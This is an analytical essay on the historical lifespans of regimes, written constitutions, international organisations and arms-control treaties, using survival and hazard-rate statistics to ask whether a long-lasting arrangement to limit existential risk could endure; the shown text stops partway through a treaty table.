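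In *Institutional Inconsistency and Political Instability*, Gates, Hegre and colleagues (2006) classified regimes since 1800 by how the executive is chosen, how far other bodies constrain it and how many people take part in politics. They expected consistent democracies and consistent autocracies to last longest, because those in office benefit from keeping the rules as they are. In a mixed regime, by contrast, a ruler may be strong enough to attack the legislature while the opposition is strong enough to demand more power. Their results supported this expectation, and later studies also found that mixed regimes are relatively short-lived.

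Some of that fragility may come from the crises in which mixed regimes begin. Friedrich Wilhelm IV of Prussia allowed an elected assembly when he faced riots in March 1848, but the same unrest made the assembly unlikely to last, and he dissolved it within eight months with the army's support.

Durations also vary widely within each type. The political scientist Barbara Geddes found in 1999 that, among autocracies after 1945, military regimes lasted about 9 years on average, personal dictatorships 15 and single-party regimes 23. In *What Makes Democracies Endure?* (1996), Adam Przeworski and colleagues calculated the expected lifetimes of democracies from data for 1950 to 1990. A democracy with annual income per person under $1,000, in 1985 dollars, had an expected lifetime of about 8.5 years, compared with 100 years for one between $4,000 and $6,000. No democracy had fallen in a country with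 income per person above $6,055, Argentina's level in the mid-1970s.

Bernhard, Nordstrom and Reenock, in *Economic Performance, Institutional Intermediation, and Democratic Survival*, note that researchers have also long linked the breakdown of democracies to poor economic performance. They studied all democracies from 1919 to 1995 to test whether the party system and the relationship between executive and legislature could reduce that effect.

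Older democracies are also safer from military coups. *Which Democracies Will Last?* (Milan Svolik, 2015) found that this risk dropped sharply once a democracy had lasted for some time, but the risk of a takeover by elected leaders did not. Hungary's elected government, for example, weakened the courts and the media, and in 2020 the Varieties of Democracy Institute, which rates political systems worldwide, stopped classifying the country as a democracy, though it was far richer than Argentina had been in the 1970s. At the end of 2024, the institute counted 91 autocracies and 88 democracies, the first time in over twenty years that autocracies had outnumbered democracies.

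Rich, old democracies still have the best survival record of any regime type, but an estimate of their risk of breakdown based on years when coups were frequent may be too low for a period in which elected leaders are the main threat.

### Would ageless dictators rule for longer?

An autocracy might last much longer if its ruler did not age. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, the economist Bryan Caplan gave an 80% chance that Stalin would still be ruling Russia if his life-extension programme had succeeded. Over the roughly seventy years since Stalin's death, that estimate implies about a 0.3% chance of losing power each year, which would give him more than 300 further years in power on average.

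Anders Sandberg disagreed, estimating from data on past dictators that ending biological ageing would lengthen the average dictator's rule by only about four years. A reply to Howard's *Forever Leaders* (2024) repeats this figure. Most dictators lose power before old age kills them. If the average rule rose from 10 years to 14, for example, ageless dictators would have about a 7% chance each year of losing power to coups, revolts or other causes, and fewer than 1 in 1,000 would rule for a century.

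The average is a poor guide to exceptional rulers. If two dictators both die in office at 80, the data can't distinguish one with an unbreakable hold on power from one who would have fallen a year later. The estimate therefore has to rely on the assumption that the hazard seen during ordinary reigns would continue for centuries. If even 2% of dictators could reduce that hazard to 0.1% a year, they would make up nearly all of those still ruling after 100 years.

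Even if rulers lived longer, though, most autocracies would still need an orderly succession. Nyrup found that the average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while that of democratic leaders has stayed around 55, and argues that democratic institutions keep replacing leaders regularly. A protective arrangement that had to last for centuries would need a similar way to replace its leaders without interrupting their work.

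### Eighty years under one order

The eighty years since 1945, with around 150 states on average, provide about 12,000 state-years of evidence. At the earlier hazard of 0.35% a year, about 42 states would have died violently, so chance cannot plausibly explain the decline. But these state-years are not independent evidence about whether the decline will last, because one international order may protect all the states. If so, they amount to a single case observed for eighty years. Even with no breakdown so far, the 95% confidence limit allows a mean lifetime for such orders as short as 27 years.

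The difference is large over long periods. At a constant hazard of 0.02% a year, a state has an 82% chance of surviving for 1,000 years. If the order instead has a 1% chance of ending each year, and the hazard then returns permanently to 0.5%, the state's chance falls to about 1.3%.

Even if the norm fails, a general return to conquest is not inevitable. Schultz's *Holding the World Together?* (2025) estimates that 80% of neighbouring pairs of states have either never had a territorial dispute or settled their last one at least twenty years ago. New disputes are very rare between neighbours that have gone two decades without one. Local habits and shared interests would therefore protect many borders for some time. Before 1945, however, forced territorial changes tended to cluster around the world wars, when one state's aggression encouraged or provoked others.

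Clustering also weakens the protection of having several states do the same job. Suppose five states each run a system to detect engineered pathogens, and each has an independent 5% chance of collapsing in a given decade. The chance that all five collapse is about 3 in 10 million. Now add a 1% chance per decade that the international order breaks down, in which case each state has an independent 50% chance of collapse. The risk of losing all five rises to about 3 in 10,000, a thousand times higher.

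## Lifetimes of written constitutions

When a regime ends but the state survives, the regime's written rules often end too. An arrangement to keep existential risk low would probably also need written rules on who holds which powers and how people may change the rules. National constitutions are the best-documented examples of such rules. About half end within two decades, and the ones that are easy to amend appear to last longest, but easy amendment also makes it harder to keep a particular rule in place.

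### The count since 1789

The main study is Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2009), *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, which covers constitutions written from 1789 to 2005. Their 2007 working paper, *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, describes the method and lists 792 constitutions. Governments had replaced 518 of these and formally suspended 82, and 192 were still in force. A document counts as a constitution if it has a title such as "Constitution" or "Basic Law", if its provisions make it the highest law, or if it creates or suspends a branch of government. About 90% qualify by title. They excluded the United Kingdom.

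A change counts as an amendment if politicians followed the existing constitution's amendment procedure, and as a replacement if they did not. The US Constitution counts as a replacement for the Articles of Confederation because its drafters ignored the procedure in the Articles. This classification sometimes fails to reflect how much the content changed. South Korea has overhauled its constitution several times by amendment, while Afghanistan made minor changes in 1990 and called the result a new constitution. On average, though, replacements change the content much more than amendments do. Across 92 features, the correlation between a new constitution and the previous one is 0.53, compared with 0.98 for a text before and after a year of amendments.

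Sources disagree on how long constitutions typically last. The Cline Center's page on the book says that only half live more than nineteen years. The publisher's description says nine, a figure that Hirschl (2010) repeats in *The Continued Renaissance of Comparative Constitutional Law*. The book's conclusion supports nineteen, giving 19 years as the predicted life expectancy, as does the team's 2007 paper, which estimates that half of constitutions have ended by age 18. "Nine" may be a misprint, or it may come from a median that ignores censoring, since a 2006 draft of the paper reports a median of eight years and a mean of 14.9. For democratic constitutions, Alberts, Warshaw and Weingast (2012) estimate a half-life of 16 years in *Democratization and Countermajoritarian Institutions*.

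A constitution's yearly risk of ending rises at first and then falls. In *Are Constitutions like Marriage?* (2009), Elkins quotes the book's estimate that the risk peaks at age 15, at about 27 endings per 1,000 constitutions a year, and drops to about 20 per 1,000 by age 50. This pattern is probably more reliable than the rates themselves, which look too low. If the risk never exceeded 2.7% a year, about 60% of constitutions would still be in force at age 19, rather than half, and the 2007 data contain 571 endings in 12,454 country-years, or 4.6% a year. The pattern is also uncertain, because the 2007 paper found two peaks, around ages 10 and 35.

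Old constitutions can still be replaced, whatever the exact shape of the hazard curve. Sweden replaced its constitution of 1809 after 165 years, and Switzerland replaced its constitution of 1874 after 125. If the hazard stayed at 2% a year from age 50, a 50-year-old constitution would have about a 1 in 180 million chance of lasting to age 1,000.

Lifespans differ greatly between regions. The 2007 paper gives means of 32 years in Western Europe, 19 in Asia, 12.4 in Latin America and 10.2 in Africa, compared with 17 worldwide. About 15% of Latin American and African constitutions ended in their first year. The Dominican Republic has had 29 constitutions and Haiti 24, together 7% of the world total. These two countries pull the world average down, as *Book Review: How old is your constitution?* (2009) suggests, but only slightly. Their 53 constitutions lasted about seven years each, so removing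 them would raise the mean by less than a year.

Drafters have not become better at writing constitutions that last. The mean lifespan was 21 years up to the First World War and 12 years afterwards, and later constitutions were still more fragile after adjusting for differences in wars, wealth and design.

### Why governments replace them

Elkins and colleagues theorize that the main threat to a constitution is a leader who wants more power than it allows. Such a leader can seek an amendment or a favourable court ruling, which leaves the constitution in place, or can suspend or replace it. Brazil's 1934 constitution barred President Getúlio Vargas from re-election in 1938, so he declared it void in 1937 and issued one that gave him more power.

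Citizens and other politicians have to enforce a constitution against a leader who commands the army, because no outside authority does. Each will hesitate to resist alone. A clear written limit helps because everyone can recognise the same breach and expect others to object. On this view, a constitution lasts longer if many people know it and regard it as legitimate, and if leaders have lawful ways to adjust it.

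The team tested these ideas with a Weibull model of 185 countries. In the main results below, a figure of 2 means that the factor doubles the yearly hazard, with the other factors held constant.

| Factor | How the team measured it | Hazard multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Coup | A coup in the same year or the two years before | 2.2 |
| Defeat in war | Military defeat or an imposed settlement | 1.5 |
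| Neighbours' changes | Each new constitution in a bordering country within five years | 1.12 |
| Ease of amendment | Easiest to amend compared with hardest | 0.05 |
| Constitutional review | A court with power to review laws | 0.57 |
| Specificity | Longest text compared with shortest | 0.26 |

Defeat in war can bring in an occupier who imposes a new constitution, as in Japan in 1946, or discredit the politicians who had supported the old one. A coup puts in power someone who never accepted the constitution's limits. Reformers also copy neighbouring countries. Hugo Chávez credited Colombia's constitution of 1991 as an inspiration for Venezuela's in 1999, which in turn encouraged reformers in Ecuador and Bolivia. The team estimates that three new constitutions in neighbouring countries within five years raise the hazard of a country replacing its own by about 40%. Constitutions can therefore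 fail in clusters, as states did around the world wars. Still, more than half of constitutions survive even major shocks.

### Inclusion, flexibility and specificity

The book links endurance to three design features. The first is inclusion, or how much different groups take part in writing, approving and maintaining the constitution. The 2007 paper measures inclusion indirectly, by whether voters or an elected convention ratified the text, whether a foreign power occupied the country during drafting, and whether the country was becoming more democratic. Public ratification was associated with longer-lived constitutions in democracies but not in autocracies, where a referendum may show little about consent. Occupation had no clear effect in the 2007 paper, but according to Friedman's *The Endurance of State Constitutions* (2014), the book finds that constitutions written under occupation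 are less stable.

Flexibility has the largest estimated effect. To measure it, the team estimated how particular rules, such as the majority needed in the legislature, affect the chance of an amendment in a given year. They then predicted that chance for each constitution as if its country were average in every other way. They could not simply count amendments, because the same political pressures can produce both amendments and replacements. A constitution one standard deviation easier to amend than average had a 70% chance of reaching age 50, compared with 13% for one that was one standard deviation harder to amend.

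Specificity, the range of topics a constitution covers and in how much detail, has weaker support than the table suggests. The team measured it by length, which runs from 165 words in Bhutan's 1907 text to over 115,000 in India's. They had predicted that long constitutions would be harder to adapt and would end sooner, but they found the opposite. By the time of the book they had reasons why detail should help. For example, drafting a detailed text forces the parties to settle disputes early, and after doing that work they are less willing to start again. These reasons are plausible, but the team adopted the hypothesis that detail helps after seeing the data, so it needs a test on new data.

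Design may also matter less overall than the flexibility figures imply. *An Epidemiological Analysis of Constitutional Mortality* (2009), the chapter of the book that reports the final estimates, describes the effect of design as almost as dramatic as that of motorcycle helmets, which cut riders' deaths by 39%. To produce the gap between 70% and 13% at age 50, design would have to cut the hazard by over 80%.

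### The United States and Norway

The two oldest national constitutions still in force have been amended at very different rates. The US Constitution dates from 1789 and has 27 amendments, each of which needed approval from three-quarters of the states. Norway's dates from 1814, and by 2014 it had been amended 316 times, in 67 different years, according to The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival*. A Norwegian amendment has to wait until after the next general election and then win two-thirds of the votes in parliament, which is slow but easier than the procedure in most countries.

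Ginsburg and Melton (2014), in *Norway's Enduring Constitution*, argue that Norway's constitution is a better model for drafters than that of the US. The US Constitution is low on all three features, since a small group wrote it, it is short, and it is very hard to change. Elkins and colleagues, in *What Makes Constitutions Endure?* (2009), compare the US Constitution to Jeanne Calment, who lived to 122 despite smoking until she was 117 and eating about two pounds of chocolate a week. Norway's foreign ministry funded the programme that published the 2014 paper, though its argument follows the 2009 book.

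Court rulings partly explain why the US Constitution has lasted unusually long. The Supreme Court has read the power to regulate "commerce" as covering civil rights and pollution, so the federal government could take on new work without an amendment. Public reverence may also help. Albert (2021) treats the Constitution's endurance and veneration as features that distinguish it from constitutions abroad.

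The survival of Norway's constitution also depended on an early concession. In November 1814, within six months of its adoption, parliament revised it to fit a new union with Sweden. Science Norway credits those revisions with saving the constitution, which would otherwise probably have lasted half a year.

By 2014, only 14 of the roughly 900 national constitutions ever enacted had reached age 100, according to a count by Ginsburg and Melton reported in The Local. That 1.6% share understates a new constitution's chances, because those adopted after 1914 could not yet have reached 100. The 2007 paper estimates that 19% reach 50. If 2% to 3% of the remaining constitutions end each year after that, 4% to 7% would reach 100. A list of two or even 14 survivors also can't show which features made them last, especially when three of the four oldest, those of Norway, the Netherlands and Belgium,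 belong to small, rich monarchies in north-western Europe.

### Clauses that no one may amend

Some constitutions include unamendable provisions, or eternity clauses, which are meant to stop any later majority from changing a rule. The oldest still in force is presumably Norway's, which forbids amendments that contradict the constitution's "spirit" and "principles". *Old and Protected?* (2017) points out that it is unclear whether the clause also prevents Norwegians from adopting an entirely new constitution.

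Unamendable clauses have a mixed record. Bolivia's constitution of 1828 prohibited all amendments until 1838, but Bolivia replaced it in 1831. France declared its republican form of government unamendable in 1884. In July 1940, after the German invasion, parliament gave Marshal Pétain the power to write a new constitution, and he ruled without a republic for four years. France put the same clause into its constitutions of 1946 and 1958. Honduras made its ban on re-electing presidents unamendable in 1982, but in 2015 its Supreme Court ruled that the ban did not apply, and the sitting president won a second term in 2017.

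Other limits on amendment have held. Germany's Basic Law of 1949 has so far kept its ban on amendments that would abolish democracy, the federal system or the protection of human dignity, though another article lets the German people replace the whole document. The US Constitution protected the import of slaves from amendment until 1808. That protection held until it expired, and Congress banned the imports from the first day it could.

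These cases suggest that an eternity clause can stop a majority that wants to act lawfully, but gives little protection against an invasion, a new constitution or a compliant court. The articles in Intergenerational Justice Review's *Constitutions as Intergenerational Contracts* (2017) all oppose permanent clauses, and its editors warn that people may be more likely to abandon or overthrow a constitution that is especially hard to change.

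### Does good design cause long life?

Stable countries may write better constitutions. If prosperous, peaceful states tend to choose moderate amendment rules, the rules will appear to cause stability that came from elsewhere. Elkins and colleagues controlled for wealth, democracy, ethnic divisions and the age of the state, but nobody can measure every source of stability. Hirschl notes that they treated these conditions less carefully than design features. *An Examination of the Long-Term Determinants of Constitutional Endurance* (Kyriacou and López Velásquez, 2015) extended the model to geography, diversity and historical legacies because researchers knew little about such long-term causes. Elkins and colleagues also find that a country's past constitutions help predict how long the next one will last, as one would expect if part of the cause lies in the country.

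Another problem is how the dataset defines the end of a constitution. Politicians who rewrite half of a flexible constitution will probably use its amendment procedure, so the dataset records the constitution as surviving, whereas those who want the same changes to a rigid one may have to break its rules, which the dataset records as its end. Flexible constitutions would then appear to last longer even if flexibility had no effect on how much the rules changed.

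The team's correlations allow only a crude estimate of how much amendments can change a constitution over time. If the text after each year of amendments has a correlation of 0.98 with the text before it, and successive changes are unrelated, about 31 such years alter a constitution as much as an average replacement does. Norway has had 67 years with amendments. *The Norwegian Constitution, A 'Living Document'* (Berghahn Books) notes that the structure and many of the articles are the same as in 1814, but also calls today's constitution "a very different text".

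Practice can change even when the text does not. Mexico's 1917 constitution did not match the country's politics until the 1940s, and real political competition came only after amendments in the 1990s. The Nazis never formally repealed Germany's Weimar constitution. In March 1933, with the Communist deputies under arrest or in hiding, parliament passed the Enabling Act by the two-thirds majority required for amendments. The Act allowed Hitler's cabinet to make laws that violated the constitution.

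Elkins and colleagues count a constitution as ended when a government formally suspends it, but not when a leader ignores it and leaves it formally in force. This overstates how long some constitutions lasted. Their rules can also understate a constitution's lifespan, because they count one that a government suspends and later restores as two.

A regime can also change while its constitution stays in force. Chile's 1980 constitution, which General Pinochet commissioned, survived the return to democracy with large amendments, and Colombia went through several changes of regime under one constitution. Only about half of all constitutional replacements took effect within three years of a regime change. Constitutional lifetimes therefore provide evidence separate from regime survival, though the two overlap.

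### Jefferson's expiry date and Madison's reply

Thomas Jefferson thought constitutions should expire after 19 years. In a letter to James Madison in September 1789, he argued that "the earth belongs always to the living generation", so no society could make a perpetual constitution or even a perpetual law. He calculated from mortality tables that most of the adults alive at any time would be dead 19 years later, and wrote that enforcing a constitution beyond that point was an act of force and not of right.

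Jefferson anticipated the objection that each generation can repeal what it dislikes. He answered that repeal is not equivalent to expiry, because the people cannot easily assemble, their representation is unequal, and factions and bribery block change. A law that expires unless renewed puts the burden on those who want to keep it.

Madison called the idea a great one but thought it impractical. He feared that a government that ended on a fixed date might leave the country with no lawful authority, and that each renewal would give factions something to fight over. He preferred to infer that people consented to existing laws if they had not repealed them.

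For existential risk, the gap Madison warned of between one constitution and the next is the greater worry. An arrangement that had to be renewed every 19 years would face 52 renewals in 1,000 years and 526 in 10,000. If each renewal had a 99% chance of success, the arrangement would have a 59% chance of lasting 1,000 years and a 0.5% chance of lasting 10,000. For a 90% chance of lasting 10,000 years, each renewal would need a 99.98% chance of success.

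Reviewing a constitution regularly without having it expire avoids the gap. New Hampshire's constitution of 1784, which is still in force, originally provided for a convention every seven years to consider changes, and stayed in effect if voters approved none. In the 2017 journal issue, Jörg Tremmel similarly proposes constitutional reform commissions at fixed intervals.

### Rigid rules and flexible ones

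Suppose a constitution requires inspections of every laboratory that works with dangerous pathogens. If the clause is too rigid, its definitions may become outdated as techniques change, and a government that finds it unworkable may replace the whole constitution. A flexible clause lets legislators update the definitions, but it also lets them exempt one laboratory after another until the inspections no longer protect anyone.

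Presidential term limits show the same problem. In Peru and Venezuela, presidents who could not get ordinary amendments passed replaced the constitution and extended their terms. In Brazil, Argentina and Colombia, presidents obtained amendments that let them run again, so the constitutions outlasted their original term limits. Elkins and colleagues cite Mexico's one-term rule as a limit no president has breached, but Congress relaxed it in 1927 so that Álvaro Obregón could return to office, and restored it after his assassination.

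On the 2007 estimates, a rigid constitution has a 13% chance of reaching age 50 and a flexible one has a 70% chance, which correspond roughly to average hazards of 4.1% and 0.7% a year. If replacing a constitution always removes its protective clause, and nobody can amend the clause in the rigid version, then the flexible version protects people for longer only when the chance of an amendment that disables the clause is below about 3.4% a year. That limit falls to about 1.6% if flexibility cuts the hazard by only 39%, the proportion by which helmets cut deaths. Neither version comes close to lasting as long as a protective arrangement needs to. Even with no harmful amendments, a hazard of 0.7% a year gives about a 1 in 1,250 chance of lasting 1,000 years.

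Replacing a constitution may do less harm than assumed above, since drafters often copy the provisions they value from the old one, as the French did with their republican clause. Drafters can also make the purpose of the inspections very hard to change and leave the technical definitions to ordinary legislation. Germany's Basic Law divides its rules this way, but the 2007 study rates each constitution's amendment procedure as a whole, so it does not test whether such a division works. Diplomats face the same choice about what to make hard to change when they decide how easily a state may withdraw from a treaty, as do designers who would bind an AI system to fixed values. Someone must still interpret a fixed purpose, and the Honduran judges responsible for interpreting such a clause set it aside.

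## Survival of international organisations

A constitution binds only one country, so a worldwide ban on dangerous pathogens would probably need an international organisation to carry out inspections and settle disputes. States have created more than 500 international organisations since 1815, and about two in five have ended, often while still young. When a large one ends, other bodies usually take over at least part of its work, but sometimes only after a gap of several years.

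### How many have ended

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2018), in *Death of international organizations*, traced 561 intergovernmental organisations founded between 1815 and 2005. Each had at least three member states, a permanent headquarters or secretariat, and regular meetings and budgets. The study excluded bodies set up by other organisations, such as UNICEF. An organisation counted as ended if its treaty expired, its members dissolved it, it merged with another body, a successor replaced it, or it showed no activity for ten years. By 2015, 218 had ended, or 39%. Successors replaced 61 of these, members dissolved 58, and 48 became inactive.

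The international organisations that ended had lasted 23 years on average, and half of them ended within 20 years. These figures leave out the organisations that survived. *Institutional design for a post-liberal order* (Debre and Dijkstra, 2020) used the Kaplan-Meier method, which takes survivors into account, on 150 organisations, 89 of which still existed in 2014. It found a median survival time of about 65 years.

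*Governance abhors a vacuum* (Dijkstra, Debre and Heinkelmann-Wild, 2023) reports 200 endings among 534 organisations in the Correlates of War dataset, a total similar to Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's. The share that ended is much lower if organisations that others replaced or absorbed are left out, as they are in *The Death of Major International Organizations* (Dijkstra and Debre, 2022). That paper also separates major organisations from minor ones, defining a major organisation as one with at least half of all states as members, strong powers such as a court, or at least 50 staff.

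| Organisations | Endings counted | Ended | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's list | All | 218 of 561 | 39% |
| Correlates of War list | All | 200 of 534 | 37% |
| Correlates of War list | Without replacement or merger | 140 of 534 | 26% |
| Major ones on that list | Without replacement or merger | 16 of 153 | 10% |
| Minor ones on that list | Without replacement or merger | 124 of 381 | 33% |

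International organisations end more often around political upheavals. In the 1930s, 25% of existing organisations ended, and in the 1940s 29% did. The share was only 5% in the 1980s, then rose to 18% in the 1990s, after the Cold War. In Africa, the worst decades were the 1950s and 1960s, when colonial rule was ending.

An organisation that faced the average risk in every decade from the 1910s to the 2000s would have had about a 16% chance of surviving all ten. That is a hazard of 1.9% a year, close to that of old constitutions, and gives less than a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting 1,000 years. But 11 of the 24 organisations dating from before 1900 still existed in 2015, compared with fewer than four expected at the average risk, so some kinds of organisation must be much safer than average.

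### Age, membership and mandate

An organisation's risk of ending is highest in its first three decades, then falls and levels off at around age 50. In the study by Scheffer and colleagues, by contrast, the risk for states rose for two centuries. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni suggests that older organisations have more expertise and that governments have adapted their procedures to them, which makes them hard to leave. The risk could also fall because fragile organisations end early, leaving the more durable ones.

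Eilstrup-Sangiovanni found that 16 of the 47 international organisations that existed when the First World War began in 1914 had ended by 1929. Those 16 were 22 years old on average at the start of the war and the survivors were 23, so age made no visible difference to survival. Membership and mandate made more difference. The survivors had 14 members on average in 1914, twice as many as the others. Only 2 of the 19 technical organisations ended, but both security organisations did. In Europe, where the fighting was centred, 9 of 12 organisations ended.

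In the full dataset, each additional member is associated with a hazard about 3% lower. This figure is less reliable than it looks because it counts members at the end of an organisation's life, or in 2015 for those that still existed, and long-lived organisations had more time to recruit. The wartime comparison avoids this problem but rests on few cases.

A smaller share of global organisations than regional ones has also ended (28% compared with 41%). In Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's statistical model, European organisations have seven times the risk of global ones, but restricted membership, which most regional bodies have, greatly reduces the risk. The raw percentages are therefore a safer guide to the size of the gap.

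A body that policed pathogens or weapons would be a security organisation, the least durable type of international organisation. *What kills international organisations?* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2020) reports that security organisations, which include disarmament bodies, are more than twice as likely to end as technical ones. If replacements and mergers count as survival, the 2018 estimates imply that security organisations end at nearly four times the rate of technical ones. Governments tend to pass a technical organisation's work to another body when it ends, but they usually dissolve security organisations or let them lapse.

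### Staff, flexible treaties and inactive organisations

Debre and Dijkstra tested whether an organisation's design helps it survive. Having more than 50 staff had by far the clearest effect. Organisations of that size had about a 77% lower hazard of ending without a successor over the whole period since 1815, and about an 89% lower hazard since 1945. Only four of them in the sample ended this way, including the League of Nations and Comecon, the Soviet bloc's economic organisation. A large staff may help because officials can broker compromises between members, find new tasks when the old ones run out, and lobby for money.

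These figures may overstate the effect. Exact staff numbers were available for only 100 of the 150 organisations, and most of the other 50 had ended. Debre and Dijkstra recorded a staff as small when the literature gave no sign of a sizeable one, so they may have misclassified some large organisations that ended long ago. Governments also tend to provide more staff for organisations they already want to keep.

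Flexible treaties made no detectable difference to survival. Debre and Dijkstra had expected withdrawal clauses, amendment procedures and loosely worded mandates to help organisations adapt, much as easy amendment seems to help constitutions. The sample included only 36 endings without a successor, so the study could have missed a moderate effect. Organisations with majority voting had a higher risk of ending in the first decade or so and a lower one later.

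Some organisations that still exist do very little. The political scientist Julia Gray found in 2018 that only half of international economic organisations were functioning. The rest were dead or "zombies", which Dijkstra and Debre describe as continuing to operate without making progress on their mandates. Gray found that capable, independent staff were the key to keeping an organisation active.

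It can be hard to say whether an inactive organisation has ended. According to Gray, the Arab Maghreb Union, a group of five North African states, stopped holding meetings in 1994 and resumed activities in 2012. Dijkstra and Debre count it as dead because its main assembly has not met since 2007, although its secretariat is still open. Most datasets would count a similarly inactive global inspectorate as a survivor until its members had gone ten years without meeting.

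### Economic crises and departing members

Economic crises seem to help some organisations survive. Among 448 organisations that existed at some point between 1970 and 2014, 73 ended without a successor, and the risk was lower for those whose members had suffered more currency, banking and debt crises. The effect was strongest for currency crises and for organisations with economic tasks. The 2008 financial crisis, for example, gave the International Monetary Fund new work as a lender to wealthy countries after many people had thought it was no longer useful. But none of the crises after 1970 was as severe as the Great Depression, and a quarter of all organisations ended in the 1930s.

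Countries often withdraw from international organisations, but withdrawals seldom end the organisation. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas 2026), a United Nations University policy brief, counts 488 withdrawals since 1914. It finds that governments typically leave to press for change, even though leaving also harms their own interests, and that many later return.

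*When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, an earlier draft paper by the same researchers, found that the organisation ended after one in six withdrawals. A single departure did not change the risk, but the risk rose as a larger share of members left. When the most powerful state in a region left, the organisation was more likely to survive, often because the remaining members made reforms to win that state back. The published version, *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (2024), is more cautious and suggests that an organisation may survive even several departures.

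The United States has since begun leaving organisations on an unusual scale. In February 2025 President Trump ordered a review of all US memberships of intergovernmental organisations (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas 2025, *Exit from International Organizations*). In January 2026 he ordered withdrawal from 66 bodies, nearly half of them part of the United Nations system. The US also left the World Health Organization (WHO) that month. Other governments have left organisations too, including three military-run states that left the West African bloc ECOWAS in January 2025, according to the UNU brief.

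The loss of American money has forced the WHO to make cuts. In May 2025 its members approved a budget for 2026–27 about a fifth smaller than the one first proposed, though they also agreed to raise their compulsory contributions by 20%. The WHO continues to operate, and nearly every state other than the United States is a member.

Organisations have survived the loss of American money before. When the US said in 2018 that it would stop funding the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, the agency persuaded other governments to pledge more, according to Debre and Dijkstra. That case involved a single agency, but many organisations have now lost the same large contributor at about the same time, so the remaining members have to decide which of them to rescue. Judging the current withdrawals by earlier, separate ones may therefore underestimate the danger.

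An organisation that survives a withdrawal may no longer be able to do its job. The remaining members of a postal union can go on exchanging letters after one country leaves. But if a country with many high-risk laboratories left a pathogen inspectorate, the inspectors would lose access to those laboratories, and an accident there could still endanger everyone.

### What happens to an organisation's work

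Dijkstra and colleagues examined what other institutions took over from 26 major organisations that had ended. They gave each organisation up to three points for the continuity of its functions, structure and legal provisions, and up to three for the continuity of its assets, including buildings, archives and staff. Other institutions fully replaced nine of the 26 and partly continued another 12. Only five had no successor, including Comecon and the Warsaw Pact, which ended with Soviet power.

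The League of Nations is one of the partial cases. Its main purpose was collective security, in which members would act together against an aggressor. Japan and Germany left in 1933 and Italy in 1937, and the League expelled the Soviet Union after it invaded Finland in 1939. Membership fell from a peak of 58 to 23. During the Second World War, a small staff stayed in Geneva, while other officials moved to Princeton, Montreal, London and Washington and helped design the postwar institutions.

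The governments planning the United Nations chose to replace the League of Nations rather than reform it, although reform would have spared them from negotiating a new organisation. They did so because the League had a reputation for failure, the Soviet Union resented having been expelled, and the United States had never joined. League officials who attended the San Francisco conference in 1945 initially had no assigned seats. The UN Charter does not mention the League, but the UN took over its Geneva headquarters, its archives and about 200 of its staff. The UN also based its Economic and Social Council on a 1939 League report.

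The League of Nations stopped providing collective security years before the United Nations replaced it. It had failed to stop Japan in Manchuria and Italy in Ethiopia, and by 1939 its members were fighting a world war. Its officials, archives and ideas survived this period, and there was no formal gap between the two organisations, because the UN Charter came into force in October 1945 and the League dissolved itself the following April.

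Other transfers also had gaps. The International Institute of Agriculture in Rome stopped working around 1939, and governments did not found its successor, the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), until 1945. When the FAO moved from Washington to Rome in 1951, two-thirds of its staff declined to go. Refugee work continued with much less money. The International Refugee Organization had an operating budget of about $151 million, whereas the UN High Commissioner for Refugees began with $300,000 for administration and no UN money for operations. The High Commissioner was soon caring for refugees whom its predecessor had not resettled.

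Dijkstra and colleagues counted a function as continuing if another body took it up for most of the same members, even after several years. The finding that 21 of 26 organisations had some kind of afterlife is therefore encouraging evidence that governments will eventually resume useful work, but it provides little evidence about whether the work will continue without a break.

### Could a body that restrains great powers last as long?

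The oldest surviving international organisation is the Central Commission for Navigation of the Rhine, which dates from the peace settlement of 1815. Other old ones include the International Telecommunication Union (1865), the Universal Postal Union (1874) and the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (1875). These organisations mostly set shared standards for practical things such as postal rates and radio communication. Every country benefits when its letters arrive abroad and gains little by breaking the rules.

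A narrow task does not guarantee a long life, as the other river commissions show. In November 1936 Germany withdrew from the agreements behind the commissions for the Rhine, Danube, Elbe and Oder. The Danube, Elbe and Oder commissions never met again. The Danube commission had its own ships, police and courts, and raised income by charging ships, so it had more independence than most international organisations today. Only one of these four similar bodies survived, so the Rhine commission's age may owe a good deal to luck.

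The Rhine commission also survived by changing with the balance of power. After the First World War, the victors moved its headquarters from Mannheim in Germany to Strasbourg in France, readmitted France and brought in Belgium, Italy and Britain. They still needed an open river, so the commission's work continued under different control. An inspectorate could similarly survive such a change, as long as the new leading states also wanted inspections.

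Restraining great powers is harder because the states an organisation most needs to restrain can do the most damage by leaving. Italy, for example, left the League of Nations after the League sided with Ethiopia. The UN has lasted longer, but its Charter gives five major powers a veto over Security Council decisions, so the Council cannot order action against any of them without that power's consent. The veto gives them a reason to stay but leaves them largely unrestrained. Arms-control treaties try to avoid this problem by having rivals accept the same limits.

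Some protective work might still be technical enough to last, such as common standards for laboratory safety or the exchange of data on outbreaks. It would remain technical only while no major power saw a military advantage in refusing to cooperate. The conference that standardised Europe's railway equipment, dating from 1882, had a purely technical task, but France and Germany fought for control of it because armies moved troops by rail. It was practically deadlocked after 1914 and dissolved in 1938.

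## Arms-control treaties and why they end

Arms-control treaties commit rival states to limit or give up particular weapons, so they resemble a protective arrangement more than river commissions or postal unions do. Of eleven major agreements since 1817, four have ended, after 13 to 31 years. All four limited weapons that great powers regarded as central to their strength. The other seven are still in force, but governments have secretly broken several of them.

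### Eleven agreements since 1817

Ages in the table run from entry into force to December 2026.

| Agreement | What it limits | In force from | End or present age | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rush-Bagot Agreement | Warships on the Great Lakes | 1817 | 209 years old | Still in force |
| Washington Naval Treaty | Battleships and aircraft carriers of five powers | 1923 | Ended 1936, aged 13 | Japan gave notice |
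| Geneva Protocol | Use of chemical and biological weapons in war | 1928 | 98 years old | Still in force |
| Antarctic Treaty | Military activity in Antarctica | 1961 | 65 years old | Still in force |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | Spread of nuclear weapons | 1970 | 56 years old | In force; North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | US and Soviet missile defences | 1972 | Ended 2002, aged 29 | The US withdrew |
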